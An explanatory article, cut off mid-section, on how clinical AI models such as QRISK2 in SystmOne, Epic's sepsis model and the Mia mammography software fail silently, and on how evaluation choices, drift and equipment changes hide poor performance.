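# Silent failure of clinical AI models in real-world care, and the skills and staff needed to detect it

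## What silent failure means and how clinical models are measured

Clinical AI models are programs that use patient data to produce something a clinician can act on, such as a risk estimate, a marked-up scan or a draft note. A model fails silently when its outputs become wrong or useless, the outputs still look normal, and nobody responsible notices for some time. All three conditions must hold. If an output looks strange, someone will probably question it, and if a pharmacist catches a wrong output the same afternoon, it is an ordinary error.

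A well-documented case comes from British general practice. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. SystmOne, a patient-record system that the company TPP supplies to general practitioners (GPs), included a QRISK2 calculator. In April 2016 TPP found that the calculator was misreading some of the codes in patients' records. Scores in SystmOne practices may have been inaccurate since 2009, according to Geddes's letter from NHS England to GPs, *QRISK2 review process*. TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, as reported in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. The formula itself was sound, and the fault did not affect the public online version or scores that GPs calculated in SystmOne by clearing the pre-filled fields and entering everything by hand.

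The harm was probably modest. The UK regulator of medicines and devices, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low. Geddes adds that the average gap between old and corrected scores was fairly small, and that the main danger was to patients whose corrected score fell on the other side of the treatment threshold. GP leaders told Pulse, a magazine for the profession, that pop-ups had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP switched the tool off, so the failure was not silent to the end. But some of the errors dated from 2009, and a clinician could not tell from the percentage alone that it was wrong.

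Unlike a silent failure, a crash stops the work, so somebody rings the help desk. A single visible error is also easier to deal with. If software outlines a lung tumour on the patient's shoulder, the radiologist can see that the outline is absurd and ignore it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, separate isolated errors, which affect one observation, from sustained errors, which lower performance for long periods. Finding a sustained error usually requires analysing a run of outputs rather than checking them one at a time. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, similarly distinguish "soft" failure, a gradual decline as the data shift, from "hard" failure, where one anomalous input causes a sudden and severe mistake. Silent failure overlaps with soft failure but is not the same. A coding error can begin overnight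 and stay hidden for years, and a hard failure can also go unnoticed if the wrong answer is presented with enough confidence.

Sometimes a system fails by producing no output. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) studied the alerts and reminders in patient records and concluded that malfunctions are widespread and often persist for long periods. Alerts that failed to fire were particularly hard to detect, presumably because clinicians also see no alert when a patient does not need one.

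It is harder to establish how often the third condition holds, because failures that nobody notices are not counted. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, says that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of adverse events involving medical devices, but *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event.

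### Three kinds of tool, and the path of one output

Risk scores in the patient record, such as QRISK2, estimate how likely a patient is to have a particular event. Image-reading software examines X-rays, scans or tissue slides and marks a finding or recommends that the patient return for more tests. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that a change of scanner or imaging protocol can degrade this software's performance, and that without audit it may stay in use anyway. Language models, the newest of the three types, write clinical text, including visit notes, summaries and answers to questions.

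Tools that write text are harder to measure than the others. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) contrasts the bounded outputs of earlier models, a category or a probability, with the narratives and ranked lists of diagnoses that newer ones generate. Evaluators can compare risk estimates with what happened to the patients, but a discharge summary may be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, and no single number captures that. The measures below therefore fit risk scores and image-reading tools best.

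Several steps lie between the data and the patient, and different people control them. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes a score for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, running in the emergency department and wards of a large healthcare organisation. In a system like this, an output goes through the following steps.

1. The data feed collects vital signs, laboratory values, drug administration, orders and clinical notes. Hospital IT staff, often together with the supplier of the record system, control which field in the record fills which input of the model.
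2. The model turns those inputs into a probability, here of sepsis within the next 6 to 12 hours. The developer controls this step.
3. A threshold, also called the operating point, turns the probability into a yes or a no. The governance team, meaning the people in a health organisation who approve, monitor, change and withdraw models, should decide where it sits, though a hospital may simply keep the value the developer supplied.
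4. The screen shows the result. Hospital IT sets this up too, and the form varies: the sepsis score triggers a real-time alert, while another system in the same study puts patients on a list for the ward team to review.
5. The clinician decides whether to examine, test or treat, and the patient gets the treatment or goes without.

Work on QRISK2 was similarly divided. Academics and doctors wrote the formula, TPP mapped the record codes onto it, and the GP made the decision with the patient. NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England, set the threshold for offering statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). The threshold was a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards, so a score of 15% fell below it in 2013 and above it in 2015 with no change to the formula. The fault was in the mapping, which neither the academics nor the GPs had any reason to check. It helps illustrate Feng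 and colleagues' argument that keeping a model safe takes close collaboration among clinicians, administrators, IT staff, developers, statisticians and regulators.

### Reading a table of 1,000 patients

To tell whether a model has got worse, one needs a measure of how good it was. Most of the common measures come from a simple cross-tabulation. In an invented example, a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition it is meant to detect.

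| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a model might flag 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 patients without it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or go on to develop it, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

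PPV is closest to the question a clinician faces when an alert appears. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, put the difference in terms of time. Sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows at the moment of prediction, and look back; PPV starts from the prediction and looks forward. It also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

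PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With the table's figures, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47% again. If the same model were used in a clinic where only 2% of patients have the condition, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the formula would give 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. About six in seven alerts would then be false, even though the model and two of its headline figures had not changed.

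Filling in the columns of such a table requires labels. A label is the recorded answer, such as a confirmed diagnosis, used to judge an output. Labels arrive late, by an amount that depends on the task. In Kopanitsa's study, staff could learn within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but the diagnoses for a tool in specialist clinics took two to eight weeks to confirm. Until the labels come in, the hospital knows the row totals (170 flagged, 830 not) but not how many patients in each row are ill. It cannot yet tell the 20 missed patients from the 810 healthy ones who were also not flagged.

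### What the AUC leaves out

Published evaluations often lead with another number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against false alarms at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs of one patient with the condition and one without, and the AUC is the share of these pairs that the model puts in the right order.

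The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it can't show whether a threshold is well placed. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with ADNEX, a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Among 894 women, its AUC was 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had cancer, and missed 20 cancers, giving a sensitivity of about 95%. If a fault divided every probability by 100, a woman at 95% would drop to 0.95%. The order would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold and sensitivity would be zero.

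Real faults are rarely this clear-cut, but a milder version is easy to produce. Afdideh and colleagues built a system for approving updates to medical AI and tested it by retraining a sepsis model on data that included a large batch of deliberately corrupted records. On a fixed test set, sensitivity fell from 0.723 for the first version of the model to 0.428, while the AUC fell only from 0.922 to 0.912. Specificity rose to 0.999. This is the pattern we would expect if patients' scores had fallen below the threshold but kept roughly the same order. The scenario was engineered, so it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. But it means a monthly AUC report could look fine while the model missed more than half of the patients with sepsis.

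Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC against critics who call it misleading. They argue that it properly measures how well a model separates people with and without the condition. They object to treating any particular AUC value as proof that a model is useful, because no value proves that.

They consider the choice of threshold a medical question. A threshold of 10% for extensive surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that treats a cancer. At 5%, the limit is nineteen for each one, and at 40%, it is three for every two that treat a cancer. When researchers asked clinicians from different countries where they would set the threshold, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A common statistical shortcut picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but this assumes that the two matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine.

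A threshold chosen in this way works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks closely match the rates at which events occur. If a model gives a group of patients a risk of 0.8, about 80% of them should turn out to have the condition. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low overall. The women had 434 cancers, 23% more than the roughly 350 the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a simple formula that kept the patients in the same order, so the AUC stayed the same. At the same 10% threshold, however, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. A model that ranks patients well can therefore still misclassify some of them at a given threshold because its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

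### Locked models in changing surroundings

Most medical AI that a regulator has cleared for sale is locked, meaning that the manufacturer may not alter it freely once it is on the market. When Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022, the FDA did not permit any changes after approval. The rule has since loosened, and manufacturers can now agree with the agency on a "predetermined change control plan", which lists in advance what they may modify and how they must test it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old. Afdideh and colleagues still describe marketed devices as generally locked. The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to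 approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

Locking a model keeps a bad update from reaching patients and means that the version in use is the version someone tested. But the hospital still changes as laboratories buy new instruments, doctors follow new guidelines, and the mix of patients shifts. The model keeps applying the relationships it learned from older data, and because its code has not changed, there is no release note or new version number to make anyone suspect a problem.

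Kopanitsa followed four systems for 18 to 24 months after launch, with models and thresholds unchanged throughout. The sepsis score's AUC was 0.80 at the start, 0.79 over its first six months in use, and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope fell sooner and further, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. The slope is 1 when predictions are spread about as widely as they should be, and below 1 when high risks are overestimated and low risks underestimated. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would have seen almost no change for the first six months. An imaging-based system in the same study had a larger fall in AUC (0.86 to 0.79) and a smaller one in slope (1.03 to 0.89), so calibration is not a dependable early sign for every tool. The study has one author at one organisation and does not name the systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

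Decline is also not certain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields got worse over time. It cautions against using that figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and treats decline as a risk to watch for.

Language models add a further difficulty because the model itself may change. When a hospital uses one through an outside company's service, the version can change while the screen looks the same. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time.

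## Why a good validation score can mislead

A model can fail silently even if nothing changes in the model or the hospital, because it may perform well below its published score from the first day. Before a model goes into use, someone validates it by running it on patients whose outcomes are already known and checking how often it was right. The result depends on which patients they chose, how they defined the disease, and which of the model's many predictions they scored. A hospital can't tell what those choices were from the final AUC alone.

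The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most heavily tested examples. Its developer, Epic Systems, makes patient-record software that held about 41% of the US hospital market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. Hospitals set their own alert threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8 for the first version.

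### Version 1 outside Epic's own data

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospitalisations at their own medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. The alert went off for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Even if staff had ignored every repeat alert, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Patel and colleagues list the sensitivity in that study as 33%, which means the alert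 missed about two in three patients with sepsis.

A later study of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The AUC ranged from 0.54 at the worst hospital to 0.72 at the best two, in figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. If they are right, a score measured at hospitals with healthier patients will overstate how well the model works at a cancer centre.

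When Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests, they got an AUC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That whole interval is below Epic's range. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because two of the three studies come from Michigan and cover overlapping dates, so some patients were probably counted twice. Still, none of the eleven pooled results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

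Some vendors' figures do hold up in outside tests. Epic's score for general deterioration, meaning an unplanned move to intensive care or death, has an average AUC of 0.80 in Epic's own figures and 0.79 in outside tests. But the AUC for Epic's end-of-life index dropped from 0.89 to 0.76. A hospital could not have told from the original figures which score would hold up.

### What counts as a case of sepsis

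Part of the gap at Michigan came from the labels. Clinicians often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis, so anyone testing a model needs a rule for deciding afterwards. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if their hospital had billed for it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing habits differ between departments and hospitals, which makes billing codes a poor guide to who had sepsis. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

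Version 1 therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. This leaves out the patients whom an alert would help most. If nobody recognised a woman's sepsis, probably nobody billed for it, so the data list her as free of sepsis, and a low score from the model counts as correct.

Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides disagreed about who has sepsis and when it starts. Epic's AUC may well have been accurate for the question Epic asked, but ward staff need the model to identify patients who are becoming septic before anyone has noticed.

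Several better labels exist, but they produce different results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. After training the model on the group's own patients, they ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, and evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

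The model's AUC depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under a rule based on the US government's measure of hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research and the one used to train the model, and 0.85 under the rule that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for tracking sepsis across the population. A vendor could truthfully report any of the three. The rules found 2,366, 5,832 and 3,881 septic encounters, respectively. Although the government rule gave the highest AUC, an alert was most likely to be right under Sepsis-3 at every threshold. This is unsurprising, since Sepsis-3 found more than twice as many septic encounters as the government rule.

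### Antibiotics as a clue

Epic included antibiotic orders among the inputs to version 1 of its sepsis model. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order is a strong hint that the patient may have sepsis. Using it as an input improves the AUC but gives the doctor no new information. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain part of the answer.

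In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the cut-off time for counting scores mattered. For each of 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they took the highest score that version 1 of the sepsis model had produced before the cut-off. They did this for three different cut-offs.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
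|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one of these orders came before the patient formally met the criteria. The model's result in the top row looks good, but in the bottom row, which covers the period when a warning could have given staff new information, it ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

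Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall, because predicting earlier is harder for any model when the record holds less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from clinicians. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. So a good part of the decline probably reflects the harder task, and the rest fits their explanation that version 1 relied on what doctors had already decided. The study covers one hospital, and its definition of sepsis combines two of the competing rules.

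A similar timing problem appeared in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 on 145,885 emergency encounters at two county hospitals in 2023. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, PPV was 7.6% and sensitivity was 14.7%. When an alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, PPV rose to 31.4% and sensitivity to 41.5%. This second definition counts late alerts as correct. For half of the septic patients who triggered an alert, the alert came only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

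Using antibiotics as a clue is closely related to a wider problem called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that goes with the right answer in its training data but would not help a doctor find the disease. Image-reading software has many opportunities to do this. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and sends everyone else to the radiology department. Pneumonia will be more common in the portable images, so software can score well by recognising the machine while learning little about what pneumonia looks like.

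The usual safeguard is to hold back some of the images during training and test the model on those. This would not help here, because the held-back images come from the same two machines and contain the same clue. Testing the model at a hospital that uses portable machines for all its patients would expose the problem. Comparing sick and healthy patients within the portable images alone would also expose it, but somebody has to suspect the shortcut before trying either test.

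### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It replaced the billing-code labels with Sepsis-3 and the old formula with a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees. It also let hospitals adjust the model's internal weights using data from their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

The first large independent test came in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting at each when version 2 went live. All four systems had tuned the model. To compare them fairly, the researchers used the threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity.

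| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Septic encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

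The AUCs are similar to Epic's own or higher, but they are a poor guide to how often the alerts staff receive would be correct. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, yet an alert in Oregon is more likely to be correct than one at MetroHealth because sepsis is more than three times as common in Oregon. At every site, at least 74% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

A hospital can't assume that a threshold from a published study will give it the published sensitivity. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, and perhaps far fewer. Emory would have caught more than 60% at Michigan's threshold of 14, but with more false alerts. Each health system had also tuned its own copy of the model, so their scores may not be on the same scale.

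Version 2 gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, so Epic advises ignoring those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, which removed 30% of the septic encounters at Michigan. The model's sensitivity was 60% among the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all septic encounters there. A hospital would be wrong to read 60% sensitivity as meaning that the model will catch six in ten patients with sepsis. Doctors may well have spotted many of the excluded patients without the model, since they were already ill on arrival.

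Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used version 2.

### The same patients and three different AUCs

A sepsis score is harder to evaluate than a single test result because a patient gets a new score every 15 minutes, or nearly 300 over a three-day stay. Evaluators have to decide which of those scores to use before they can calculate an AUC.

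*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on this decision. The preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, between August and October 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%). The hospitals ran version 2 untuned in a silent trial, so its scores could not influence treatment.

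The researchers began with the usual method, which gives each hospitalisation one score. They took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient did not develop sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%.

Applied to 1,000 hospitalisations, those figures mean that about 33 patients have sepsis. The model flags about 20 of them and misses 13. It also flags about 120 (12.4%) of the 967 patients without sepsis, so staff have 140 flagged patients and six false alerts for every true one. For half of the 20 flagged patients with sepsis, the warning comes two hours or less before sepsis begins. Among the 860 patients without an alert, 13 develop sepsis, so the absence of an alert is right 98.5% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 96.7% for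 a program that never flagged anyone.

This scoring method is flawed because it uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and doctors cannot know in advance when sepsis will begin. Tuttle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the scores available at the time. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour through the stay and averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUC was now 0.62, and PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. At that ratio, clinicians are likely to stop paying attention to the alerts.

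Much of the difference arises because the first method excludes alerts outside the eight-hour window. If a patient triggers a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, the Monday alert is not counted. Short stays also improve the first method's results. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to produce a false high score, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

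Tuttle and colleagues calculated the third AUC with repeat alerts muted. Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, to spare staff from repeats. When alerts were muted for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute the drop to early false alerts, which can block later correct ones. Suppose an alert goes off at 8 a.m. and sepsis begins at 5 p.m. The alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours before sepsis. Any alert from 9 a.m. onwards would have been correct, but alerts are muted until 4 p.m., so staff can get at most one hour of warning instead of eight.

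Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute and recommend that hospitals use a similar one. They found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. The two studies are compatible, since one mainly measured how many alerts staff receive and the other how well those alerts separate septic patients from the rest. The 0.53 may also understate the model's value, because the nurse in the example did see an alert at 8 a.m. and may have watched the patient more closely all day as a result.

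The AUC per prediction was lower than the AUC per hospitalisation at all four systems in Wong and colleagues' study and at Mass General Brigham, but the size of the drop is much less certain. Other hospitals that graded individual predictions got better results than the 0.62 at Tufts. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within twelve hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Those hospitals had tuned the model and Tufts had not, which may explain some of the gap. The Tufts method of averaging hour by hour may explain more, and it leaves out patients whose sepsis began in the first two hours. The preprint also covers only eleven weeks at one regional group.

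Tuttle and colleagues don't claim that their method should replace the usual one, and it also requires choices, such as how far ahead to look. Which result a hospital needs depends on how it plans to use the score. If a high score puts a patient on a list that a team reviews during the stay, the per-hospitalisation figure is a reasonable guide. Wong and colleagues calculate that such a team would evaluate between four and eight alerts for each true case. If the score interrupts a nurse with an alert that requires immediate action, the per-prediction figure is closer to the nurse's experience. In Wong and colleagues' study, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within twelve hours.

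### Patients behind the average

Even a well-chosen average may not describe any particular group of patients. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their per-hospitalisation results by age, using the same threshold of 25 for every age group.

| Age | Hospitalisations | With sepsis | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
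| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |
| All | 31,951 | 1,049 | 0.86 | 62% | 88% |

More than half of the sepsis cases were in patients over 69, and the AUC for that group was 0.75. The overall AUC of 0.86 is higher because many of the patient pairs used to calculate it compare a septic 80-year-old with a healthy 25-year-old, which almost any model would rank correctly. A doctor on a ward full of elderly patients has to work out which of them have sepsis, which is harder.

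The threshold works poorly for the youngest group, even though their AUC looks fine. The model missed 35 of the 54 septic patients under 34. In the oldest group, it flagged nearly a third of patients without sepsis. By the table's figures, that group accounted for about six in ten false alerts but only a quarter of hospitalisations. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the young septic patients but add false alerts among the oldest. The estimate for the youngest group rests on few cases, so the exact miss rate is uncertain, but the contrast with the oldest group is large.

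A routine fairness check could have missed this. The AUC was 0.86 for both men and women, and between 0.84 and 0.90 across racial groups. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check by age, sex, race and ethnicity at their four systems and found that performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group.

How patients enter the hospital can affect a model's performance as much as their age does. At Mass General Brigham, the overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were people who went home from the emergency department, and they hardly ever had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. The easy emergency department cases raise the overall score without making the model more useful for admitted patients, so a hospital that wants it mainly for its wards should ask for results from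 that group.

Age and route of admission are in the record, so an analyst can quickly split the results by either. Other groups are hidden because nobody has recorded who belongs to them. For example, software might look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube shows up on later images. Suppose a test set contains 100 collapsed lungs, 70 with a tube and 30 without, and the software finds 68 of the first group and 12 of the second. Its sensitivity is 80% overall but 40% among the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

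All 100 cases are labelled "collapsed lung" in this test set, so no standard report would separate the patients with a tube from those without one. Someone would have to go through the images and note which ones show a tube. If the software has learned the shortcut of looking for the tube, it will fail in the hidden group, the patients who don't have one.

### How much better version 2 is

In Wong and colleagues' study of four health systems, version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. They kept version 1 running in the background after version 2 took over the alerts, so both scored the same patients. Version 1 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was between 7% and 14%. These results give organisations still on version 1 a strong reason to switch.

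Version 2 also seems to depend less on what doctors have already decided. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the cut-off, much as Kamran and colleagues had done for version 1, and the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the order for antibiotics or blood cultures, their AUC under Sepsis-3 held steady, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. That is still far above version 1's 0.47 at Michigan, though the patients and the definition of sepsis were different.

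Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, counts a patient as septic only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated are still labeled non-septic, as they were under the old labels. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. None of the AUCs for version 2 measure how well the model performs on such patients.

The evidence for local tuning is weaker than the evidence for the new version. On the usual per-hospitalisation measure, the untuned model at Tufts had an AUC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four systems that had tuned theirs. Wong and colleagues could not say how the untuned model would have performed at those four, because all of them had tuned it. Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have improved the results at Tufts, which is plausible because the model would have learned from the hospital's own patients.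 Testing this directly would require running tuned and untuned copies on the same patients.

A disappointing validation also does not prove that a model is useless. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers a different product, used in two children's emergency departments. The model did worse than its vendor had reported. But when its alert fired, nurses called a short team meeting about the child, and after the hospitals introduced the alerts and meetings, the average time to the first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes. The time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 minutes to 102, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 septic children to 52 of 1,114, a difference that could be due to chance. The study compares the periods before and after launch without a control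 group, so the meetings or some other change in care may explain part of the improvement.

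## Changes in equipment, data, patients and practice

Even if a hospital chooses its test patients carefully, defines the disease sensibly and measures the AUC accurately, the model can go wrong a year later because something around it has changed. Some changes happen overnight, such as a software upgrade on an X-ray machine or a new code for a drug. Others build up over months as the mix of patients shifts or doctors change how they treat them.

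### An upgrade to the X-ray machines in Aberdeen

In British breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Researchers in Aberdeen checked how Mia, a commercial AI program, would have handled 55,916 screens from their regional service between 2016 and 2019. The screens were several years old, so the program could not affect anyone's care. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold.

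Mia would have recalled 48% of the women at the threshold its vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set beforehand, compared with the 5% the screening service had recalled. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold was far too low for the scores it produced on images from the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a model of X-ray machine on which nobody had evaluated it. Kheiron used about 16,000 of the screens to calculate a higher threshold for the site.

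The new threshold exposed a second problem, a sudden jump in Mia's recall rate on each of four machines. The monthly rate was 8% to 13% before the jump and 24% to 39% afterwards, although Mia itself had not changed. Information stored with the images showed that each jump followed an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The four machines were upgraded at different times, so coincidence is unlikely.

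The human readers had no trouble with the upgrade. The first reader's sensitivity was 85% before it and 88% after, and specificity hardly changed. Presumably the upgrade changed how the images looked in ways that a trained person adjusts to without thinking.

Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. With these, Mia would have recalled 13% of women, down from 48% but still above the UK screening standard of less than 9%. It would have caught 277 of 303 cancers. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of women and caught 261 cancers. So few women with cancer had attended since the upgrade that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra cases to set the thresholds. A service using Mia in routine care would have had to wait until it had seen enough cancers, or borrow cases from elsewhere.

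If recalls tripled, staff would probably notice soon, because they would have to see all the extra women. An upgrade that lowered scores would be more dangerous. Recalls would fall, which most services would welcome, and the missed cancers would surface one at a time over the three years before each woman's next screen.

### Google's system at two London services

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a newer program from Google. The researchers first tested it on mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, and followed the women's records for 39 months. The program found 54% of the cancers diagnosed in that time, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with the reader's 95.2%.

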